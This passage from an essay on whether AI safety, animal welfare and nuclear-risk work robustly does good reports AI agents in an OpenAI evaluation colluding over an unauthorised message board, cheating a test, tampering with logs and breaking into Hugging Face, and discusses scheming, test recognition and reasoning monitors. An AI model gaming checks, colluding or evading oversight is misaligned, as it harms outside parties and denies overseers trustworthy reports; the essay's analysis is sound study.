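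OpenAI also saw test recognition rise during ordinary training for capability, and expects it to keep rising in stronger models. Researchers checked whether the training against scheming had worked by reading the models' reasoning, which OpenAI says works only if developers don't train the reasoning itself to look good. A penalty like the one in Google's run would therefore make this check less reliable.

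The study is fairly strong evidence that the training reduced covert behaviour, as intended, because it found a fall both in test environments and in realistic conversations. It is much weaker evidence that the fall outside tests is close to thirtyfold.

### Removing hacking material from training

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights (the numbers that determine how it works) it planned to make public. Moonshot tried to reduce the model's hacking ability, a decision that AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) links to concern that increasingly autonomous AI could make cyberattacks much worse.

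Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent.

The removal moved the target as intended, but not very far. It reversed only 9.5 points of a 57.5-point rise, about a sixth, leaving the new model 48 points above its predecessor. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that the two models share the same base and differ mainly in their later training, where Moonshot used much more computing power for the new model across hundreds of kinds of task. General skill at programming and at carrying out long tasks probably also helps with hacking, in which case removing the obvious material could have only a limited effect.

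To judge the removal, we should compare the model with the version that Moonshot would otherwise have released, which gives a fall of 9.5 points. The predecessor's 33 per cent is more relevant to judging the release as a whole, because that means comparing a world with the model to a world without it. An intervention that makes a product less harmful can pass condition (i) even if the product still makes the world more dangerous.

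The test score is also only a proxy for misuse. An attacker needs only one method that works, so a drop from 90.5 to 81 per cent may make little difference to someone who can try repeatedly. Once the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can train the model further, including on the kind of material that Moonshot removed. The removal could still deter attackers with little skill or money, but only evidence about attacks could show whether it does.

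### Effects outside the experiment

Most of these results cover months at most. The combined figure for prison visits uses each trial's first follow-up, and no trial followed its participants for more than two years. In Virginia, 42 per cent of the original sample had dropped out by nine months and 55 per cent by twelve, so the researchers could conclude less from the later follow-ups. A test of an AI model usually ends when the model finishes its task.

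Side effects are a bigger difficulty, because an experiment compares two groups that live in the same world. Suppose that the father's reminders start a quarrel every weekend, and that the quarrel sours the mood on heads days and tails days alike. If reminders add five minutes of practice and the quarrels cost three units of family happiness on every day of the week, the comparison gives

- practice: 25 − 20 = +5 minutes;
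- happiness: (−3) − (−3) = 0.

Even if the father measured happiness every day, he would conclude that reminders have no effect on it, because any effect that is equal in both groups cancels out when he compares them.

For example, AI safety research might make companies complacent. If OpenAI had taken the thirtyfold fall in covert behaviour as a reason to release riskier systems, comparing trained models with untrained ones would not have revealed it. DiGiovanni's other reasons for expecting safety research to backfire also depend on what companies and researchers outside the experiment do, so even a perfect measure of covert behaviour would not rule out that the research makes an AI takeover more likely.

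Experiments can provide some evidence on condition (ii), but only about side effects that differ between the groups and that someone thought to measure. The Ugandan researchers discovered the harm to writing because they tested several skills. A trial of prison visits in Mississippi found no significant effect on offending, but found that fewer pupils dropped out of school, which the investigators could not explain.

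None of these experiments provides evidence about outcome robustness. The prison trials rested on the assumption that less crime is better, which nearly everyone would accept. It is also easy to agree that AI systems should not deceive their users. But a donor who funds work against scheming in order to keep humans in control of the future still has to ask whether human control would be better.

Larger interventions are even harder to test, because there may be only one AI industry or one national law to change. Liebman argues that evaluators focus too much on precise estimates of narrow programmes and should also study changes to whole systems, even when they can only use less conclusive methods, such as comparing conditions before and after.

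## Observed side effects of AI safety work

People can look for the harms that critics of AI safety work predict by watching what companies and their models do, although nobody can compare the AI industry with one that had no safety research. The critics worry that safety work makes developers bolder, speeds up AI, does damage during tests, and reveals weaknesses in software before anyone has fixed them. DiGiovanni adds that safety work could affect the risk of war.

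### Bolder developers

A safety measure makes risky behaviour less dangerous, so people may respond by taking more risks. Economists call this *risk compensation*. The classic study is Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). Engineering studies implied that US highway deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without legally required car safety devices. Peltzman concluded that the law had not reduced deaths. Some of his data suggested that fewer people died inside cars but more pedestrians were killed, as one would expect if better-protected drivers drove less carefully.

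Later tests are less discouraging. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, 2003) found that seat belts reduced deaths overall, though by less than the US government had estimated, and found no significant sign of more careless driving. *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit, 2007) found that professional racing drivers took more risks as their cars became safer. Risk compensation does happen, but it often falls well short of cancelling the benefit.

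For AI too, the net effect depends on how much more risk developers take in response. If a safety technique cuts the danger of each release by 40 per cent, developers would need to take about 67 per cent more risk to cancel the gain, since 0.6 × 1.67 ≈ 1. If they take 50 per cent more, the total danger still falls by 10 per cent.

A driver who speeds may die in the crash, but an AI company would bear only a small part of the losses from a global catastrophe. It does bear the cost of lawsuits and bad publicity. Safety work is therefore most likely to make a company take more risks when it removes embarrassing behaviour but leaves rarer and worse dangers in place. Such work protects the company but does little for the other people those dangers threaten.

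A public disagreement in August 2026 illustrates how hard complacency is to recognise. OpenAI slowed its model scaling and paused some training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two main reasons: a break-in by its own AI agents in July, and early signs that its next model might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Anthropic did not pause, arguing that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and considered a pause unnecessary as long as its safeguards held.

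A critic could call this complacency, because the safeguards had become a reason to continue. But continuing is also the right decision if the safeguards work. To tell complacency from a sound decision, we would have to know how well the safeguards work and whether Anthropic would have paused without them.

DiGiovanni counts complacency as a violation of condition (i) because it could raise the risk of an AI takeover, which safety work is supposed to lower. The condition is violated only if complacency adds more risk than the work directly removes. Nobody has measured either amount for AI, but the research on cars gives some reason to expect that complacency would cancel only part of the benefit.

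### Failures that come later and do more damage

Safety work might do harm even if developers stay as cautious as before. *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2025) presents a thought experiment about a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher, but it wouldn't prevent the fall. Refusing would be kinder, because she would break a few bones instead of dying.

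Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

Cappelen and colleagues present an argument that we should not provide safety measures. They define a failure, roughly, as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They present the argument as a puzzle for people who reject its conclusion, who must decide which premise to give up. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, since clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

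The conclusion depends heavily on the first premise, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose that without safety work, AI fails this year and kills 10,000 people. With safety work, there is a probability q that AI never fails; otherwise, it first fails ten years later and kills 10 million. The expected number of deaths with safety work is then (1 − q) × 10 million, which is below 10,000 only if q is above 99.9 per cent. If the later failure would kill only twice as many people as the early one, q would only have to exceed 50 per cent.

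Optimists reply that safety can improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this for three reasons. Every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices. Near-perfect safety needs very fine control, whereas causing damage does not. Even if safety and danger stayed level on average, chance would sometimes put danger ahead. These are good reasons to expect some failures, but whether safety work is worthwhile also depends on how quickly the damage from a failure grows, which the paper does not estimate.

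Another reply is that we could soften the fall instead of preventing it, for example by hanging a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues expect such measures to have the same weaknesses. But they concede that handles fixed to the rock would help her climb and let her slow a fall. A higher fall might then do less damage, which would contradict the second premise.

The reply that seems most damaging is that preventing a small first disaster can reduce total harm even if larger ones follow. Suppose a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. If we save it, the first successful attack kills fifteen times as many people, but total deaths fall from 432,000 to 430,000. Cappelen and colleagues agree that we should save the village, but they answer that the AI case is less certain, because the later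 disasters might not happen and because the loss of the village might lead the town to protect itself.

That answer assumes that precautions work, which the rest of the argument gives us reason to doubt. An early disaster could also help by ending AI development, but Cappelen and colleagues call it naive to expect that even from a large disaster, and a small one seems less likely to do it. If the precautions fail and development continues, the early failure adds to the deaths from later ones, as in the village case. Their argument therefore depends on small disasters teaching people something they could not learn in a less harmful way.

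Readers on the online forum LessWrong raised two further objections to Cappelen and colleagues' argument. One was that the main safety measure some campaigners want is a halt to AI development, which would prevent more powerful systems instead of helping developers build them. The other was that developers are rushing ahead even without promising safety methods, so withholding those methods may not stop AI from becoming more powerful.

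AI has not yet caused a failure on the scale the paper defines, so there are no past cases to check the second and third premises against. If a donor's target is the expected damage from AI failures, postponing them until they are worse violates condition (i). If the target is the number of failures in the next ten years, the work meets condition (i) but may not be outcome-robust, since delaying a failure might not be good.

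### Acceleration

Cappelen and colleagues also suggest that AI that seems safe may attract more funding, which would bring dangerous systems sooner. Safety research can also speed up AI more directly. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's judgements of its answers, and this method later made ChatGPT much more useful to the public. *What just happened?* argues that the three leading companies, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, turned "alignment research" (work on making AI systems do what people want) towards making their models more capable, though its main point is not that faster progress has been bad for the world.

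Warnings about AI may have had a larger effect than research. A commenter quoted in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* writes that ideas about alignment, and the communities interested in them, played a substantial part in the founding of those three companies. The commenter would feel better about a world in which none of the companies existed, but is quite uncertain about this.

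One contributor to *The AI people have been right a lot* describes the opposite view, that AI would have developed in much the same way without the safety movement. On this view, companies would probably have done some of the same research anyway, because customers don't want a product that nobody understands. If this is right, the movement did little to speed up AI, but also little to make it safer.

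*AMA*, DiGiovanni's question session of July 2026, discusses early publicity about AI risk as a test case. DiGiovanni had cited it as work that presumably seemed robustly good at the time but may have backfired by encouraging people to found AI companies and adding to the excitement about AI. DiGiovanni treats such cases as evidence that more such reversals remain undiscovered.

Ben West, a participant, asked for the clearest known example of a reversed verdict, in which learning of some consideration moved people from a narrow range of estimates on one side of zero to a narrow range on the other. West doubted that the publicity was such a case, guessing that most people involved had ranges that "comfortably straddled zero".

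DiGiovanni thought the standard was too strict, because if people move from a wide range centred above zero to one centred below it, that is still some evidence that their first verdict depended on arbitrary choices. DiGiovanni agreed that the kind of reversal West had in mind would be the clearest evidence, but offered an example from animal welfare instead.

West replied that people had known about the danger all along. Bostrom coined the term "attention hazard" in 2011 for the danger that drawing attention to something helps people misuse it. West remembered someone at a 2015 conference who thought that MIRI, one of the first AI safety organisations, did more harm than good for this reason. If West is right, the campaigners misjudged a risk they knew about, which is an ordinary mistake rather than a case of unawareness. DiGiovanni answered that they may have known about the danger only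 in outline, and given it too little weight because they didn't know the specific ways it could arise.

DiGiovanni's answer is plausible but hard to test, because once a risk turns out larger than people thought, one can nearly always say that they had not understood it in enough detail. But West's memories show only that some people had the idea, not that most campaigners had weighed it properly.

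The value of this work clearly became less certain, but we can't yet call this a clear reversal because neither participant showed that the publicity was harmful. The publicity may have helped to start AI companies, but it also brought in many of the people who now try to prevent catastrophes.

West thought that effective altruists today mostly discuss more precise versions of what they discussed in 2016, and that their evidence had changed more than their list of hypotheses. Another participant objected that the movement is too young for its own record to tell us much, and that a better example might be gunpowder, which alchemists discovered while looking for a way to live forever. DiGiovanni acknowledged in a 2026 summary that the disagreement about cluelessness depends partly on intuitions about how to extrapolate from past discoveries of this kind.

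Speeding up AI development violates condition (i) if losing time to prepare raises the risk of takeover more than the research lowers it. It could also violate condition (ii), because everyone would have less time to prepare for powerful AI's other dangers, such as new weapons.

### Damage done by tests

Companies test their models for dangerous abilities, and to test whether a model is good at hacking, they have to let it try to hack something. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing this way broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the results of their six days' work at OpenAI's offices.

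OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents, according to Greenblatt's summary, in separate environments, but they communicated over several days through an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they found a way to cheat on the test. They then worked together to get the scoring system to accept their cheats, and even tried to tamper with logs to do so. At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part.

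eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, have disclosed incidents in which their models gained access to real organisations during evaluations.

The evidence for this side effect is much stronger than the evidence for complacency or acceleration. Investigators could read what the agents wrote and did, and these agents would not have attacked Hugging Face that week if OpenAI had not been testing them. A test is meant to show what a model can do, so harm to an outside company is an off-target effect and falls under condition (ii).

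The main reply is that the break-in gave OpenAI a reason to tighten its controls. OpenAI says it slowed its scaling to make time for stronger monitoring and containment at every stage of training. The Next Web reports that the new monitoring requires 20 per cent extra computing, and that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki warned that a model's reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect its motives. Monitoring that relies on this reasoning could therefore miss some problems. Axios reports that OpenAI is also rewriting a document on AI risks that mostly dates from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

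We don't know whether these measures address the cause of the break-in. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants investigators to answer, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, compared with the six days its own staff had. One reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, the version of the report on LessWrong, criticised OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms on the investigators' access.

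Whether the tests did more good than harm depends on what we compare them with. If OpenAI had not tested the agents, the agents might have done something similar later while working for customers, and the damage could have been worse. If OpenAI had isolated the agents properly, it might have learned much the same without harming Hugging Face. The incidents are therefore a stronger argument against testing agents without proper isolation than against testing them at all.

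OpenAI slowed down only temporarily while it worked on its safeguards. The new containment makes further training safer if it works, but if it only appears to work, it helps the company build stronger systems before the next failure.

### Software flaws that nobody has fixed

AI companies also use their models to look for flaws in other people's software so that the maintainers can repair them before attackers find them. If the models find flaws faster than the maintainers can repair them, the list of known, unrepaired flaws grows.

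A private report to a maintainer exposes people only if details leak, or if attackers study the repair and use the flaw against those who haven't installed it yet. Attackers with similar AI tools might also find the same flaws independently. In that case the search does no harm, but it does little good if repairs are slow.

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports more than 100,000 recorded flaws in software generally for 2026 up to mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent.

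Because the total number of flaws has grown, the steady share implies that the number exploited has risen too. At a rate of 1.4 per cent, attackers would exploit 700 of 50,000 flaws and 1,400 of 100,000. If they had ignored all the additional flaws, the share would have fallen to about 0.7 per cent.

Even so, the increase does not show that defensive searches caused more attacks. Attackers use AI too, and some flaws enter the records only because someone has already exploited them. To find out whether defensive searches led to more attacks, researchers would have to trace individual flaws and compare attacks on those that defenders found first with attacks on the rest. The figures cited here do not include that comparison.

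If the aim is to reduce successful attacks, a net increase in them would breach condition (i). If the aim is to get flaws fixed, every repair counts as progress, and any attacks that the search for flaws makes possible fall under condition (ii). In both cases, the remedy would be to put more effort into repairs.

### AI rivalry and war

DiGiovanni gives a great-power war fought with new weapons of mass destruction as an example of a breach of condition (ii). Safety research could contribute to such a war in at least two ways. AI is more useful to armies when they can control it, so a breakthrough in control might lead one government to deploy military AI earlier and make its rival afraid of falling permanently behind. Warnings that AI could decide who rules the future might also persuade governments to race to build it, or to attack a rival before it succeeds.

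The opposite effect is just as easy to describe. Better safety methods could reduce the risk that a malfunctioning weapon starts a war, and shared concern about AI could give rival governments something to agree on.

No such war has happened, but that is very weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose AI rivalry has lasted ten years, with a 26 per cent chance of war each year. The probability of ten peaceful years would still be 0.74¹⁰, or about 5 per cent, so a decade of peace is only just enough to rule out a yearly risk that high by the usual statistical standard.

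A donor needs to know how much safety research changes the risk, which is much harder to observe. If the research raised the yearly chance of war from 1.0 to 1.1 per cent, a researcher would need roughly 160,000 years of history with it and as many without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

Any evidence therefore has to come from other cases, such as the nuclear arms race. The comparison is uncertain because governments built nuclear weapons, whereas private companies develop most advanced AI. The risk of war is one reason the range for "Other" in DiGiovanni's worked model is wide, and no observation so far is much reason to narrow it.

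### The missing counterfactual

Records of the Hugging Face incident could show what the agents did and why. But to show that safety research caused complacency or acceleration, we would have to know what companies would have done without it. Comparing companies doesn't help much, since OpenAI and Anthropic read the same research, hire from the same pool of people and react to each other's decisions.

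Comparing different years is also misleading, because people spend more on safety as AI becomes more dangerous. Suppose that spending doubles while the number of serious incidents rises from 10 to 15 a year. The extra money prevented half the incidents if there would otherwise have been 30, but caused three if there would otherwise have been 12, and the published record would look the same in both cases.

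Better records could settle part of the question. If a company's internal documents showed that managers released a riskier model because a safety result had reassured them, that would be good evidence that complacency occurs. But safety results might also have delayed other releases, so we would still have to estimate which effect was larger.

In *AMA*, West asked whether a better theory could replace the missing comparison. If social scientists understood movements that try to shape new technologies as well as twentieth-century economists understood economies, would we still be clueless about building an AI safety movement? DiGiovanni suspects that we would, because success at predicting the next few years would not show that the theory could predict the far future precisely enough, and a theory that relied on argument alone would have to cover an enormously complicated set of causes. However,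 DiGiovanni does not think that escaping cluelessness requires observing the far future, and allows that sufficiently advanced AI might find a way around the problem.

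## The tests applied to animal welfare, nuclear risk and extreme suffering

Researchers can test a change on chicken farms by comparing hens in cages with hens outside them, and they can see results within a couple of years. AI safety research has no such control group, and neither do campaigns against nuclear war or efforts to prevent *s-risks*, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale.

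Each of these causes has a different weakness. Reducing the suffering of farmed animals is a good target on most moral views, but a reform that helps one species can hurt another. Preventing nuclear war is a widely shared aim, but lobbyists have little idea how governments will respond. Preventing s-risks is perhaps the most robust target, but such outcomes are so unlikely that an intervention's small side effects may matter more than its benefit.

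### Criteria for near-term work on animals

DiGiovanni (2025), in *What to do about near-term cluelessness in animal welfare*, asks which interventions are better than doing nothing when even their effects over the next few years are uncertain. The answer leaves out far-future effects that nobody knows how to weigh, which is a controversial step. For the effects that remain, DiGiovanni proposes three criteria:

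- The benefits outweigh every harm that we have as much reason to count as the benefits.
- This verdict does not depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers.
- It still holds after an adjustment for considerations nobody has thought of.

Suppose a donor is considering a charity that wants fish farms to stun fish with electricity before killing them. Humane slaughter might make people complacent about using animals, which might one day lead them to mistreat digital minds. It might also teach people to care about more kinds of beings. DiGiovanni would set both effects aside. But farm workers may botch the stunning so often that the fish suffer more than before. The donor has to count this harm because it is as concrete as the benefit.

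Some harms are worth checking for in almost any animal project. Less farmland can mean more wild insects, whose lives may contain more suffering than happiness. A subsidy for humane methods can lead farmers to raise more animals. Blocking a factory farm in one place can increase imports from a worse one elsewhere. A donation that fills one charity's budget may free another donor to fund a harmful project instead.

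The criterion about arbitrary numbers often matters when a project is new. Suppose campaigners for insects are considering an aggressive tactic that nobody has tried for insects. In DiGiovanni's invented record, the tactic worked in 15 per cent of all past animal campaigns and backfired in 5 per cent. In campaigns for small animals, it worked in 5 per cent and backfired in 10 per cent. If a success and a backfire matter equally, the tactic has a net benefit of 10 percentage points on the full record and a net harm of 5 on the narrower one, so it breaks even when the full record gets a third of the weight. The narrower record is more relevant but contains very few campaigns, and the donor has no basis for choosing a weight above or below a third.

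One way to adjust for unknown considerations is to favor projects that are less exposed to them. DiGiovanni prefers projects that have short, simple causal paths and directly measurable results, and that can be stopped. Recruiting people to the animal movement does poorly by this standard, because the recruits may go on to support interventions that are not robust. Timing also matters, because if a project increases wild-animal suffering now and is supposed to make up for it by creating a kinder society later, the benefit is more exposed to surprises than the harm.

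### A chicken reform that could help or harm

DiGiovanni's main example is a campaign to make companies adopt a new welfare standard for chickens. The standard may raise the price of chicken and eggs, and some shoppers will then buy fish and shrimp instead. Fish and shrimp are mostly smaller than chickens, so it takes more of them to provide the same number of calories. Farmed fish also spend much longer in captivity than chickens raised for meat, which live for about 40 to 60 days.

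The imaginary donor has only rough guesses about two effects of the reform. For each year of chicken suffering it covers, the reform might add 0.5 to 25 per cent of a year of suffering among fish and shrimp. It might also remove 5 to 30 per cent of each chicken's suffering. The table shows the net change in suffering for the four combinations of these extremes.

| | Fish and shrimp suffer 0.5% more | Fish and shrimp suffer 25% more |
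|---|---|---|
| Chickens suffer 30% less | −29.5% | −5% |
| Chickens suffer 5% less | −4.5% | +20% |

DiGiovanni gives only the best and worst of these figures and concludes that the decision to fund the campaign looks arbitrary. The other two combinations are favourable, as is the midpoint of the ranges, which gives a net reduction of 4.75 per cent. The result is harmful only if the reform does little for chickens but drives many shoppers to fish. That combination may be less likely than it looks, since a reform that changes little on the farm might also add little to the price. Under the maximality rule, though, the donor would have to rule it out, not just find it unlikely.

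The sum also gives a year of suffering the same weight in a shrimp as in a chicken. If a year of suffering were less than a fifth as bad in fish and shrimp as in chickens, even the worst combination would favour the reform. Farm data alone won't settle whether it is, because that is a judgement about animal minds.

Economists could narrow the other range. A *cross-price elasticity* measures how much sales of one product change when the price of another rises by one per cent. If E is the elasticity of fish and shrimp sales with respect to the price of chicken, the extra suffering for each unit of chicken suffering is

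price rise × E × (fish and shrimp suffering ÷ chicken suffering),

where the last term compares the totals behind what people eat now. Suppose the reform raises prices by 10 per cent and that fish and shrimp suffering is ten times the chicken total. The donor's range of 0.5 to 25 per cent then corresponds to elasticities from 0.005 to 0.25. Good evidence that the true figure is below 0.05 would be enough to favour the reform, because the extra suffering would stay under 5 per cent, the smallest benefit in the example.

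The example leaves out that people buy less chicken when its price rises. If sales fell by 5 per cent and each remaining chicken suffered 5 per cent less, total chicken suffering would fall by 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or nearly 10 per cent. That would nearly double the smallest benefit, but the harmful case would remain.

*Food for thought* (Bouyssou, Jensen and Yu, 2024) collects more than 50,000 elasticities from 444 studies in 87 countries, covering 14 food groups, ten of them animal products. However, the estimates depend on the method. In the United States, for example, data from shop tills give larger elasticities for meat than official price statistics do. *Understanding British household demand for sustainable and nutrient dense seafood products* (Chalmers, Revoredo-Giha and colleagues) cites a finding that British demand for most seafood depends more on income and changing tastes than on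 price. This is mildly reassuring for a British chicken campaign, but it is not an estimate of how many people switch from chicken to shrimp. The donor needs that figure separately for each kind of seafood, because a kilogram of shrimp contains far more animals than a kilogram of salmon.

### Verdicts that changed

If people replace beef with chicken, many more animals suffer, because it takes nearly 200 chickens to produce as much meat as one cow, according to Faunalytics' *Quantifying The Small Body Problem* (2025). Animal Ask's *Animal welfare in the United States* warns that raising the price of beef might therefore cause more suffering than it prevents.

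Cattle also take up a lot of land. When farmers give up pasture, wild insects and other small animals may multiply there and suffer. DiGiovanni considers pasture the clearest case of this harm, but returning cropland to wild habitat might also spare insects painful deaths from pesticides. The reversal depends on whether insects suffer and how much that matters, so someone who thinks that most wild insects have good lives, or no feelings, would draw a different conclusion.

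The evidence on switching to smaller animals is better, though still thin. Faunalytics and Bryant Research pooled studies of attempts to make people eat fewer animal products and found no overall increase in consumption of small animals. But they also found no overall decrease in consumption of animal products. This makes the first result less reassuring, because people who haven't given up beef have no reason to replace it. The studies varied a lot, and in some, people ate more chicken or fish. Only six tested appeals to health, which often promote those foods over red meat. Rearranging menus and shop displays to favour plant-based food reduced consumption of small animals.

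Ben West, who doubted that early publicity about AI risk was a case of unawareness, also doubts that the switch to smaller animals was one. West remembers people discussing the switch years ago and thinks they may have misjudged a known risk. Either way, a donor considering a campaign against beef needs an estimate of what people will eat instead.

Cage-free eggs are a harder case. Moving hens out of cages lets them perch, forage and bathe in dust, and one large funder, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $40 million to the cause. In *animal welfare has an evidence problem*, matthes (2026) argues that the evidence is mixed. In a study of a large US farm, hens in a cage-free barn had stronger bones and behaved more naturally, but they also had worse foot injuries, were more aggressive, and died at over twice the rate of caged hens.

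Cynthia Schuck-Paim of the Welfare Footprint Institute, which studies animal suffering, replied that the comparison was unfair. The farmer had decades of experience with cages and none with cage-free barns, the chicks meant for the barn grew up in cages, and only caged birds got veterinary treatment. The egg industry also paid for the study. Her own analysis of more than 6,000 flocks in 16 countries found that cage-free deaths fell as farmers gained experience, and that there was no difference between the systems in recent years. But matthes reexamined the underlying data and found that most of the direct comparisons still showed more deaths without cages, and that progress in the important French series had slowed.

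Deaths are also only a rough guide to suffering. A farm can keep sick hens alive and laying until the end of the production cycle, while a healthy hen outdoors may be eaten by a fox. Lewis Bollard, who has long funded cage-free campaigns, says mortality is one of more than 20 things one could measure. His confidence rests mainly on a general belief that animals like to move around and on experiments in which hens work to reach nests and perches.

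The injuries are a real reason to doubt condition (i), that the reform moves its target the right way, but they don't reverse the conclusion. They suggest that the benefit depends on how well farmers manage the new barns, which a campaign can ask companies to improve.

### Killing farmed invertebrates faster

DiGiovanni tentatively favours humane slaughter for farmed invertebrates such as shrimp and insects, or at least research into it. Most of the reasons concern side effects:

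- These farms use little land, so changing them has little effect on wild animals.
- If shrimp or insects became more expensive, buyers would mostly switch to larger animals and so kill fewer of them.
- Changing the last minutes of an animal's life is less likely to make farming more efficient than changing its living conditions.
- Few other donors fund this work, so a gift is less likely to push their money towards something harmful.

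The switch to larger animals is good only if a cow or a fish doesn't matter enormously more than a shrimp, and DiGiovanni admits that this could bring the cluelessness back. Still, the case that condition (ii) holds is stronger here than it is for the chicken reform.

Condition (i) is less secure than it might seem. The Shrimp Welfare Project, a charity, gives farms electrical stunners if they agree to stun a certain number of shrimp before putting them in ice water, instead of using ice water alone. matthes points out that only two scientific studies had tested electric shocks on whiteleg shrimp, the main farmed species, with four to six animals per treatment. One of them, *Behavioural and neurological profiles after electrical stunning and cold shock* (Somerville, Ellis and colleagues, 2027), recorded the shrimps' nerve activity. The table shows how many shrimp had activity below a tenth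 of its normal level, according to matthes and Krzysztof Wojtas, who replied for the charity.

| Treatment | Animals below a tenth | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Strong shock, then ice water at 0 °C | 4 of 4 | within about 3 minutes |
| Weak shock, then ice water at 0 °C | 3 of 6 | within 30 minutes |
| Ice water at −2.5 °C, no shock | all | within 4 minutes |
| Ice water at 2.5 to 5 °C, no shock | 4 of 5 | about 28 minutes |

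A strong shock does much better than ice water that is slightly too warm, but a weak shock may be worse than very cold water alone. Wojtas argues that farms in hot countries can hardly ever keep the water at −2.5 °C, so the last row is the realistic alternative. That seems fair, but farms that let their ice melt may also set their stunners badly. The charity says it trains farm staff to use the stunners and has unpublished evidence from dozens of harvests, much of which it can't share because the farms want confidentiality.

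The Shrimp Welfare Project's *University of Stirling Study (2026)* reports that shrimp that don't flip their tails in the cold water after an effective shock seem to be insensible. Workers can see a tail flip without special equipment, so farms could check whether the stunner is working.

Nobody has yet established which signs reliably show pain in shrimp, so even a much larger study would leave some doubt. But a study with more animals, commercial machines and realistic water temperatures would answer most of the questions on which matthes and the charity disagree. A donor could pay for that research now and decide afterwards whether to fund the machines.

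### From an extinction button to a lobbying campaign

No experiment of this kind is possible for nuclear war. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, a short story by Jim Buhler for the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), approaches the problem through a series of choices, each a little more realistic than the last. Each choice is a station on a railway line that at some point crosses the border into Arbitraryland, where people's beliefs about how to do the most good are no better justified than the opposite beliefs. Passengers want to stay on as long as possible but get off before the border, and they don't know where it is.

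The story assumes that human extinction is bad, so that only implementation robustness is in question. In shortened form, the stations are:

1. Don't press a button that is certain to make humanity vanish.
2. Stop a superhuman AI that is trying to kill everyone.
3. Stop the world's best bioengineers from releasing a pandemic designed to kill everyone.
4. Stop the leaders of all nuclear states, or just the US president, from trying to kill everyone.
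5. Stop the president from launching a nuclear first strike on Russia.
6. Convince the US government to stay in the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, or to spend more on preventing that spread.
7. Try to convince it to take the risk of extinction from nuclear weapons more seriously.

Buhler describes the last of these as perhaps the first choice that matters in the real world. Vaguer projects, such as building a community of people who worry about nuclear risk, lie beyond it.

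At the button, the action and its result are the same. From the second station onwards, the attack might fail, and a passenger called Tony raises the "Smokey Bear effect", named after the mascot of an American campaign against forest fires. Putting out every small fire can leave a forest less resilient, so that later fires are worse. Similarly, people who survive an attempt to wipe them out may become better at avoiding or surviving the next one, and preventing the attempt would deprive humanity of that lesson.

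A small calculation shows when this matters. Let k be the chance that the attack kills everyone, r the later risk of extinction if the attack never happens, and s the later risk if people survive it. Preventing the attack lowers the total risk of extinction only if

r < k + (1 − k) × s.

Suppose that surviving an attack would halve the later risk, from 10 to 5 per cent. Preventing the attack then reduces the total risk if the attack has more than about a 5.3 per cent chance of killing everyone. An attack by a hostile superhuman AI would easily exceed that threshold, but a first strike on Russia might not. If the strike had a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, letting it happen would give a total risk of about 6 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for preventing it.

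But the survivors could end up with worse values or riskier technology, as Brauner and Grosse-Holz warn. If the later risk rose to 15 per cent instead of falling to 5, the strike would bring the total risk to about 16 per cent, and preventing it would clearly help. Nobody has watched a civilisation recover from a nuclear war, so there is little evidence for choosing between these numbers. Tony adds that a strike on Russia would affect some countries far more than others, which could change later risks in ways that are hard to predict.

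This doubt doesn't make nuclear war acceptable to someone who cares about the people it would kill. It arises because the target is the total probability of extinction at any time in the future. If the target were deaths over the next ten years, stopping the strike would easily meet condition (i).

Implementation robustness weakens again between the fifth and sixth stations, where the task changes from stopping an attack to persuading a government. Tony suggests several ways that even successful persuasion could go wrong. Rivals might see an American programme against the spread of weapons as an attempt to pressure them, and put their forces on a more dangerous footing. A government that worries more about nuclear war might worry more about Russia and be quicker to retaliate. Officials might also pay less attention to AI.

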